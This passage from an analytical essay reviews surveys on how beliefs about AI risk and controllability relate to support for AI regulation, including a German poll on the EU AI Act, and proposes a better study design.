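The answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to want AGI sooner, while the other saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent and was more cautious. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the claim that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI. This suggests that beliefs about control help explain policy preferences, although people who want AGI may also persuade themselves that they could turn it off.

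Industry respondents in Field's survey agreed least that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, averaging 1.86 compared with 2.29 among academics, which counts against a simple explanation based on self-interest. However, the published averages suggest that the industry group had only 14 people and the group of safety researchers only seven.

### What happens when estimates change

If policy views depend on risk estimates, changing the estimates should change support for action. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered the same questions before and after a discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

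The median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among people who had heard little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Agreement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

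These figures are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, because people chose to attend a talk with an alarming title. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with Soares, who gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Support had little room to rise, since 93% already agreed. And people can call something a global priority without supporting any particular law.

In their risk question, Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so the answers estimate the risk without strong regulation. If they had also asked for an estimate under a specific law, they could have measured how much each respondent expected that law to reduce the risk.

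A study for MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative came closer to doing this. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025 and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. They thought 18 of the risks were each more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They expected only five to stay above 10% with cost-effective precautions.

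The comparison shows that these experts expected precautions to help, but "cost-effective precautions" isn't a specific law. They might also disagree about who should enforce the precautions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, when asked for their three biggest concerns, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% chose the centralisation of power. A powerful regulator might reduce the first danger but increase the second.

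### Opposing a law and opposing regulation

A German survey shows that people can reject a particular law without rejecting regulation. The polling firm Forsa interviewed 1,506 people by telephone for the German government in June 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed the results in *Understanding support for AI regulation* using a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the answers depend on one another.

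About 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI. Among those who thought the EU's rules were too strict, 72.9% still did, compared with 93.4% of those who thought the rules weren't strict enough. The 72.9% is a model estimate, and only about 170 people thought the rules were too strict.

The model also connects people's fear that AI will become uncontrollable with their view of the EU's rules:

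| "I fear AI will become uncontrollable" | Not strict enough | Appropriate | Too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 17% | 55% | 20% |
| Somewhat disagree | 14% | 64% | 14% |
| Somewhat agree | 28% | 54% | 11% |
| Strongly agree | 48% | 35% | 9% |

More fearful people tended to want stricter rules, but the relationship was weak. Even among the most fearful, 44% thought the EU's rules were appropriate or too strict. Cremaschi and colleagues report that fear of uncontrollable AI explains 87.7% of the variance in views of the rules, which seems far too high. Based on their own probabilities, fear explains only about 9% of the variance in whether people answered "not strict enough".

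Only 23% of respondents had heard of the EU's rules, so most were judging a law they knew almost nothing about. The survey also had no question about the probability of catastrophe.

### What a better study would ask

None of these surveys measures a numerical risk estimate, the main mediating beliefs and support for a specific law in the same people. A study that did would ask each participant for:

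- the chance of a clearly defined disaster by a set date, both without a particular bill and with it;
- the chances that officials would apply the bill well, that an organised interest would capture the regulator, and that a national law would pass anyway;
- what they think would happen if one company or country stopped, and how much people would lose if AI's benefits came later;
- whether they support the bill, and what change would reverse their answer;
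- their employer, shares, funding and hopes of future work in the industry.

Researchers could also test motives by randomly varying the questions. Half the participants from each company might read a version of the bill that exempted their employer. If they objected to its liability rules on principle, the exemption shouldn't make them more likely to support it. To detect risk estimates stated for effect, researchers could ask some participants to answer anonymously and others to answer for publication under their names.

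Motivated reasoning would be harder to find because it can change the beliefs that connect a person's risk estimate to the policies they support. Employees of a company that opposes a bill might sincerely doubt that the state would enforce it well. Comparing only people with the same view of the state would then hide the bias. Researchers could instead ask AI employees how well the same officials regulate insurance or water, where the employees have no special stake. Someone who considers those officials competent at everything except AI should be able to explain the difference. Researchers could also question people before and after they join or leave a lab.

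Such a study would need many more people from industry than Field had. Researchers would need about 170 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 15 percentage points in their support for a bill. They would probably also have to persuade the labs to let employees answer freely.
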